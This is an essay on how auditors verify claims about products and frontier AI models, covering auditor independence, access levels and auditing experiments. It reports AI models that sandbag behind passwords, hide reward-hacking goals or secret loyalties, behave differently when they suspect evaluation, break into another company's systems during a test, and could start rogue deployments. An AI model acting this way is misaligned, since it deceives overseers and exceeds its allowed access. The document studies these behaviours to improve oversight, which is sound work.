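The obvious equivalent of a road test is to examine what a model does for real users. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, favours this. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that test environments are not enough by themselves, and that auditors also need samples of the model's behaviour from times when it does not suspect it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

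*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a compromise that OpenAI has tried. Before releasing a new model, the company takes real conversations with an earlier one, removes identifying details, keeps the opening turns and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI says the realistic context seems to reduce evaluation awareness significantly. But the method finds only problems that are common enough to appear in current traffic. The conversations also come from people using an older model, so they may not include requests that only a more capable model would attract.

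Steinhardt's objection also applies to the Volkswagen case. The road tests worked, but they came after people had driven the cars for years. With an AI model that could help someone make a weapon, a discovery in the usage logs may come too late. Built tests can present situations that no user has created yet, but the model may recognise them. Chiodo's point also still holds, because a built test alone cannot show that the model would act the same way outside it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits.

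Outsiders have more difficulty checking AI models than the West Virginia researchers had checking cars. Anyone can borrow a diesel car and test it on a mountain road, but other people's conversations with an AI model are private, so an auditor needs the developer's permission to sample them.

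## Who chooses and pays the verifier

An auditor who needs a company's permission to do the work has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The company may also pay the auditor, or decide whether to hire them again next year. An auditor can have all of these ties to the company and still meet ISO's definition of a third party.

### The parts of independence

Whether a verifier is independent of the maker depends on five things:

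- Who selects the verifier? A maker that can choose may look for a lenient one.
- Who pays? A verifier who lives on the maker's fees has something to lose by reporting bad news.
- Who can dismiss the verifier, or end its access?
- Who sets the scope? A maker can keep an honest verifier away from the weak part of the product.
- Who controls publication? A finding that the maker can suppress does not help buyers.

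The Mount Sinai researchers who retested Theranos were independent in all five ways, because Theranos did not know about the study. The fire laboratory BRE was far less independent of Celotex, which chose and paid the laboratory, designed the wall it tested, and generally did not release the reports.

Many verifiers are independent in some respects but not others. For example, a large American bank cannot choose or dismiss the government examiners who work in its offices, and the examiners decide what to look at. National banks pay for their own supervision through a levy, but this does little harm because they cannot withhold it. However, the examiners must keep their reports confidential.

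### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also advised Enron on some of the partnerships that kept debts and losses out of Enron's accounts, so it had to audit arrangements it had helped to make. Shortly before the bankruptcy, Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, largely because of such partnerships.

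Enron could influence who at Andersen reviewed its accounts. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at the firm, objected to several of Enron's transactions. Enron complained, and in March 2001 Andersen took Bass off the account. A month earlier, Andersen partners had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year and decided to keep Enron.

Fees explain only part of Andersen's failure at Enron. Enron provided less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had little reason to risk its reputation for one client, but the Houston partners who handled the audit had much more to lose. Andersen also said that Enron had hidden documents from it, and a fully independent auditor might have missed them too.

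Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under a new non-profit overseer that decides who may audit, investigates and sets fines (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, though a committee of outside directors now does the hiring.

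### Boeing's authorised representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, engineers called authorised representatives decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of an aircraft met the rules. Boeing selected them, paid them and controlled their careers.

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. The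 pilot described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that authorised representatives knew of the simulator result and did not tell the FAA.

The committee also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey, in which 39 per cent of the representatives who answered had perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not establish that pressure changed any particular decision, and people who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond. But the worry about reporting suggests that the FAA would not have heard about much of the pressure. Government employees were also susceptible to influence, and the committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

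Defenders of delegation point out that the FAA has far too few engineers to check everything itself and that the manufacturer's staff know the aircraft best. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the system worked and should continue. Congress kept the system but passed a reform in December 2020 that requires the FAA to approve each representative, gives representatives direct contact with FAA advisers and forbids the company to interfere with their work. Boeing still pays its representatives, and a panel set up under the reform reported in February 2024 that the company had fewer opportunities to retaliate against them than before but could still do so through salaries and furlough rankings.

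### The Gujarat experiment

Neither American reform had a control group, so it is hard to say how much either improved the checking. Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, on a study that did have a control group.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hire and pay. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

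The system had several safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000.

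The study covered all 473 plants in two regions that needed an audit from a private firm. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
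3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

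Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. In this group, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than an excellent one. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance, a rate of about 6 per cent.

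The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move an average plant to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from honest audits because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. If the regulator had ignored the reports, the plants would have had little reason to clean up.

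In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more truthfully for the plants assigned to them than for the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules only as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that each rule depends on the others, because back-checks are a weak incentive while a reputation for leniency still brings in clients, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. Their cost estimates suggest that higher pay was not enough by itself. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the fee rose by only about 21,000. An auditor who took the new fee and invented the readings would, on average, have earned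 more than an honest one, at least until the readings were checked. Duflo and colleagues also have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy further improved reporting in the second year.

It is uncertain how well the package would work elsewhere. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so a permanent scheme would need public funds or a levy on plants. About three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit, and rules about auditors cannot make audits more honest if plants don't submit them.

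### What a one-in-five chance of a check can do

Suppose an audit team files false reports on 15 plants, the most it may audit in a year, and each report has an independent 20 per cent chance of a back-check. The chance of at least one back-check is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96.5 per cent, and the average number is three. The chance of at least one would fall to 54 per cent if each report had a 5 per cent chance of a back-check, and to 14 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance.

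Pollution varies from day to day, so a back-check that disagrees with the auditor's reading does not prove that the auditor lied. An auditor may get one low reading by chance, but low readings at three different plants are harder to explain that way.

Back-checks work less well against an auditor who lies only once, for a valuable client. That auditor has an 80 per cent chance of escaping a check. To deter a single lie worth 10,000 rupees, the penalty must exceed 50,000 rupees (10,000 ÷ 0.2), even if every check exposes the lie. Regulators therefore need severe penalties if they check rarely.

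### Who pays AI evaluators

Evaluators of frontier AI models are closer to the auditor with one valuable client, because each writes a few reports about a handful of developers. But the best-known groups do not depend on developers' fees. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It is funded by foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract from the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. METR does use "significant free tokens" from developers, which let it run their models without paying.

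Some of the donors have ties to developers. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and it has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz is the main source of money for Coefficient Giving, which gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. These ties don't show that a donor has influenced a finding, but they support the call by Brundage and colleagues for auditors to disclose their financial relationships. Those disclosures should also cover the investments of the auditors' donors.

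Developers also have influence because they control access to their models. Even a developer that pays an evaluator nothing can select it, dismiss it and limit what it has time to test. Apollo Research (2026) notes that several companies have voluntarily let some outside groups test models before release, and these companies can stop whenever they like. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on training models not to act covertly, so it tests a research partner's products. METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report published in 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers had days instead of weeks before a release, and often had to share one connection with a cap on its use.

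METR has nevertheless criticised a company that gives it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Anthropic continued the relationship and gave METR more access five months later. But METR was criticising an argument about a risk that was probably low. Nobody knows whether a developer would be as tolerant of a finding that could stop a major release.

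### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Among his reasons, Amodei cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

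Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for other companies. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights the admission in the essay that, although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

The evaluators may publish their findings. Krywko reports that Anthropic kept the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

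Six days after the essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on the findings. They also asked for a time limit on the redaction process and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Some signatories run evaluation groups that would benefit from more of this work, but many are academics.

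In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. It says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But in December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture had announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to business customers and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. The partnership is hard to reconcile with the forum's condition about other business, and Accenture's position resembles Andersen's at Enron, where the auditor also had consulting work to protect.

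### What METR could publish

On 5 November METR published two documents based on unusually deep access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The company said it wanted to keep other developers from using confidential details to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted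 material and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Earlier redactions had mattered less. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato said on METR's behalf that the omitted material did not affect its conclusions. Readers of the Anthropic assessment can see METR's judgement but cannot check most of the reasoning behind it. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have read it differently.

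### Objections and replies

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, thinks a developer that reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic's ban on removing findings because they are unfavourable partly addresses this problem, and METR did publish an unwelcome finding about the early-warning threshold. But the company decides what counts as proprietary, and a developer can weaken a conclusion by removing the evidence for it.

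Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of how to speed up AI research would help competitors and could increase the risk the evaluators are studying. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also accepts redactions to protect intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then judge whether each redaction was necessary, which readers of the public version can't do.

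Chiodo and Edwards also worry about auditors working beside the people they audit. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo says that auditors and staff go for drinks together, and the staff "become almost your friends".

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, but its history supports Edwards. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to review its bank supervision. Beim found that examiners deferred too much to the banks, and one interviewee had seen capture set in within three weeks. Evaluators who work off-site stay more independent but learn less, and Chiodo himself says auditors need access to people above all. Rotating the team would help, as would the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor.

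Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The second point is more serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners, while Anthropic's commitment and its choice of METR are both voluntary. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers by proposing to make the arrangement compulsory, with embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

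Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its own disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

The political attacks concern similar ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. Critics also object to links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a major danger. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

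METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That timing means a board seat could not have been a conflict during the investigation, but an interest in a future seat could have been. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to evaluate its models. These are good reasons to let such people do the work, but disclosure is still necessary, and an investigator still needs to step aside when a spouse has a direct interest.

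The alternatives have their own conflicts of interest. Large consultancies have fewer social ties to AI researchers, but they often sell services to developers or build products on their models. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Competitors would look hard for faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them and an opportunity to learn each other's secrets.

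Random assignment would keep developers from choosing their own evaluators, without requiring evaluators who have no ties at all. Anthropic's legislative proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from choosing the most lenient one. This resembles part of the Gujarat package, but AI evaluations would be harder to back-check. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later and compare the two numbers. For AI, a second team can rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests on the same model, but no instrument can measure whether a catastrophic risk is low.

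## How much a verifier must see

An auditor with no ties to a company can still miss a serious fault if the company doesn't let them look where the fault is. When an inspection finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how likely the inspection was to find a fault if there was one.

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new blood analyser has a dangerous fault. Let *p* be that chance, and let *d* be the chance that an inspection would find the fault if it exists. After an inspection that finds nothing, the chance of a fault is *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*). Two inspectors can therefore both truthfully write "we found no fault" and leave the hospital with very different risks. A clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent if the inspection would catch the fault nine times in ten, but only to about 18.4 per cent if it would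 catch it one time in ten.

More inspections help only if they differ from each other. Ten independent inspections that each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault would together find it about 65 per cent of the time, but ten inspectors who open the same panel and run the same test may do no better than one.

### Four kinds of access

An auditor with black-box access to an AI model sends it requests and sees only the answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and its activations (the values it computes while answering), and usually lets the auditor retrain a copy. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, documents, logs and staff.

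| Access | A claim it could confirm | A claim it could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model refuses 99 per cent of the requests on this list | The model lacks the knowledge to answer them |
| Grey-box | The chance of this exact answer to this request is below one in a million | A thief who retrained the model could not get the answer either |
| White-box | Retraining on these 1,000 examples does not give the model this skill | The company never trained the model on the test questions |
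| Outside-the-box | The company ran this test before release and followed its own release rule | The model will refuse dangerous requests from the public |

The grey-box example shows how many trials a little extra access can save. By the rule of three, a black-box tester would need about 3 million clean trials to support "below one in a million". A tester who can see the model's probability for each word can multiply them and get the figure from a single request. However, the figure applies only to that exact wording, and the model could give the same dangerous advice in many other words.

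Outside-the-box access provides a different kind of information from white-box access. Even an auditor with all of a model's weights cannot learn from them how many bad test results the company left out of its system card.

### EUCLEAK

Passports, bank cards and computers contain secure elements, small chips that must protect secret keys even from a thief holding the chip. Accredited laboratories evaluate these chips under an international scheme called Common Criteria. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab described how to extract a secret key from chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers.

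The flaw was in the way the chips signed messages. For each signature, the chip picks a new random number *k* and calculates

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *d* is the secret key, *h* is a fingerprint of the message, *r* is a number derived from *k*, and *N* is a fixed public number. An attacker can see everything except *k* and *d*. Anyone who learns *k* can therefore rearrange the formula and calculate the key, as *d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*.

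To find *k*⁻¹, Infineon's software ran a series of divisions whose timing depended on the numbers involved. Roche measured the timing with an electromagnetic probe held over the chip. Infineon had tried to hide *k* by multiplying it first by a random number, called a mask, but the mask was too short to stop the attack. A thief would need the device for a few minutes and would then spend about a day computing. The equipment cost about €10,000, plus €30,000 for a better oscilloscope that Roche thinks was unnecessary.

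Roche estimates that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations, all at the top two of the scheme's five levels of vulnerability analysis. The entries in the paper's chart of public certificates add up to 77 certification reports, which supports the estimate. But the reports cover only 19 chip models, and many were renewals of existing certificates. The count also assumes that all these chips contained the flaw. Roche carried out the full attack on two products, found strong signs of the flaw in two more and suspected it in the rest. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that suspicion.

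If 80 independent evaluations each had even a 5 per cent chance of catching the flaw, the chance that all of them missed it would be less than 2 per cent. It is more likely that the evaluators shared a blind spot. Researchers had published attacks on a related method of finding *k*⁻¹, but Roche knew of none on the method Infineon used, which a 2020 paper had described as considered safe. An evaluator may have noticed the uneven timing and thought the mask was enough.

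The evaluators missed the flaw even though they could read Infineon's source code, which Roche could not. Roche bought a cheap smartcard with a similar chip, loaded it with known keys and studied how its signals changed. The work took two years, with long pauses and several dead ends. A laboratory that has to examine a whole chip to a deadline would struggle to justify spending that long on one calculation.

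But Roche did need access to the source code to check the repair. When Infineon offered a chip with corrected software, Roche declined because the correction would be hard to confirm without that code, and left the check to the official evaluators.

According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by Germany's information security agency needed new certificates with updated software. NinjaLab still advised people to keep using affected security keys, because a key that a skilled thief could copy protects an account better than no key.

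### Checklists and attacks

A checklist reviewer compares a product or its documents with a list of requirements, while a penetration tester tries to break in. If the maker of the blood analyser says the machine accepts only signed software updates, the reviewer looks for the signing procedure in the maker's files, and the tester tries to install a forged update.

The reviewer covers every item on the list, and a second reviewer should reach much the same result. The penetration tester can find weaknesses that are not on the list, but the result depends heavily on the tester's skill and time. A tester who breaks in through the network may never look at the update procedure.

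The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a similar trade-off. It says that document review can expose bad reasoning, such as treating the absence of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the working system, and reviewers who do no testing are worse than dedicated attackers at finding new ways to attack the system. The forum also describes a third method, in which an outsider reruns the developer's own tests. This can reveal mistakes in how the developer ran or scored the tests, but not dangers the tests didn't cover.

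### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' scale is based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. It applies to whole companies, because an accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of the company that owns it. A company may run a well-guarded public chatbot alongside an internal research model with far wider permissions. It may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights poorly secured, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

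An audit at AAL-1, the lowest level, lasts from a few weeks to a few months and mainly covers one system. The auditors query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning, turn its filters on and off, and receive a limited amount of internal information. They largely accept the company's statements without verifying them. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but they would not catch intentional concealment.

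An AAL-2 audit takes months at least. The auditors have grey-box access, interview staff in several departments, and see internal safety arguments, records of computing use, and samples of logs and training data. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examine is the one in use. They assume the parts they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. They should catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but not a hidden training run or sophisticated fraud.

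An AAL-3 audit lasts several years and gives auditors white-box access to every model, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision. Someone other than the company pays for it. The auditors trust that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. They should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but a company that corrupted the monitoring could still fool them.

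At AAL-4, several independently selected teams watch the company continuously. They inspect its buildings without warning, use logs that show any tampering, and take apart samples of its hardware. They rely on little more than well-studied cryptography and the assumption that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat. They should be able to detect even a small hidden training run. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4 to verify, for example, a safety agreement between the United States and China.

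They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2, and that the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-year. They said the top two levels were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

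Theranos kept records of its failed quality checks, so an auditor at something like AAL-2 would probably have found them. But an auditor who assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone could easily miss a trick like Celotex's hidden boards, and the levels designed to catch such tricks do not exist yet.

### Hunting for a planted flaw

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real AI model, so it is hard to know what share of them an auditor finds. Researchers get around this by planting a flaw and asking auditors to look for it without telling them what it is.

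Anthropic ran such an auditing game in 2025. One team trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that graded it, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams then investigated, and three found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. That single failure might have had other causes. Training data would also help less in finding an aim that a model had developed without anyone writing about it.

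The UK AI Security Institute set a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which performed below their true ability unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team of the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. It then had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models. This time it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model honest.

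To make the task harder, the red team had trained the sandbaggers to copy the answers of a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. It also gave models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, which set off false alarms. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the blue team had caught one of the two sandbaggers in 40 person-hours.

Retraining was the most useful method. Training on a single correct worked example restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities, even if they can't tell whether the model was sandbagging. They caution that password-locked sandbagging may be easier to remove than sandbagging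 a model develops on its own. The study also had only one blue team and ten models across both rounds, too few to estimate detection rates reliably.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them run far more trials. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. It succeeded if any guess was right.

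| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that has the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| A white-box tool that pushes the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

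The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but did little in a comparable group that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often underused a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A more capable auditor might have got more out of the white-box tools, so the result does not show that white-box access is unnecessary.

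Not all the black-box tools were available to ordinary customers. The most successful one bypassed the chat format and had the model continue raw text. Developers generally do not let customers do this, so an auditor would need special permission.

These experiments offer a rough way to estimate *d*, the chance that a search finds a flaw. If *d* were 58 per cent, an audit that found nothing would lower a 20 per cent probability of a flaw to about 9.5 per cent, compared with 13.9 per cent for ordinary chat. But every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the agent would flag a clean model. False positives were the UK team's main problem. An auditor using such a figure should test a mix of clean and flawed models, with planted flaws that resemble the one people are worried about.

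### What evaluators received in 2026

Evaluators get very different amounts of access. Some had only days with a model before its release, while a METR team at Anthropic now has access similar to an employee's.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, lies between these extremes. From 16 February to 16 March, METR could read the models' raw reasoning, and the companies answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the AI agents working inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

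No company could veto the report, and METR calls this an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. Unpublished drug trials pose the same problem. METR also says that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and that its need for good relationships with the companies affected such decisions. This disclosure helps readers judge the report, though they still can't see what METR left out.

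Other evaluators have had access suited to narrower questions. For its joint study with OpenAI on covert actions, Apollo Research could read o3's raw reasoning, which ordinary users do not see. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), versions of its systems with and without safeguards. Evaluators can compare the two to see whether the model itself refuses a dangerous request or a filter blocks it.

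Nobody needs permission to examine a model that its developer has released for download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its 2025 assessments of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as having "no company involvement". Downloading a model gives an outsider white-box access for as long as they like, but not the training data, the internal test results or a chance to question the staff.

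The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 asks for much more access than most evaluators receive. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, want embedded evaluators to have the same access as a company's "highly privileged employees", including the systems, data, tools and offices used by senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. The evaluators could also speak to relevant staff one on one and take concerns directly to the board. The letter makes an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

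The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. This is a good safeguard against a shared blind spot like the one EUCLEAK probably exposed, as long as the organisations think differently. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that they would, and argues that many of the forum's twelve member organisations have overlapping staff and funders. The letter itself says that embedded evaluators should not replace wider access for independent researchers.

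### Secrecy, security and interviews

Developers have several reasons for limiting access. The Frontier Model Forum says that rerunning tests takes a lot of time and computing power, that some methods reveal trade secrets, and that companies cannot securely share some infrastructure. Detailed descriptions of safeguards could also help someone get around them. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law restricts access to some data, that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information, and that an auditor who works for several developers could carry secrets between them.

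The security objection is the most serious, since a company cannot recall its weights once a thief has copied them. But auditors can examine weights without taking them away. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, much as companies let a small "clean team" see a rival's confidential files before a merger. Cryptographic methods may eventually let auditors check some claims without seeing the weights. Chipmakers already show evaluators the source code of products that protect passports and bank cards, so secrecy is a better reason to control auditors' access than to refuse it.

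Some refusals will still be reasonable, and outsiders will have trouble telling which. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disputes. They want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records. Otherwise a company could get a better audit result by hiding the worst evidence.

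Even generous access to files may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because "these auditors need access to people, primarily". This is an exaggeration, since federal inspectors found some of the best evidence against Theranos in its quality-control records. But an auditor has to know which records to ask for. The inspector who toured Theranos in 2013 never saw the room with the company's own machines, and a laboratory technician might have disclosed its existence in a private conversation.

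Interviews can also uncover problems that the company doesn't know about and so couldn't have documented. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews with employees. In one case, these questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about how its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

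The auditor also has to understand the answers. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can properly examine that role's work. Few outside groups could meet this standard at a frontier developer, even with access to everyone who works there.

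## Proving a result without revealing the model or the test

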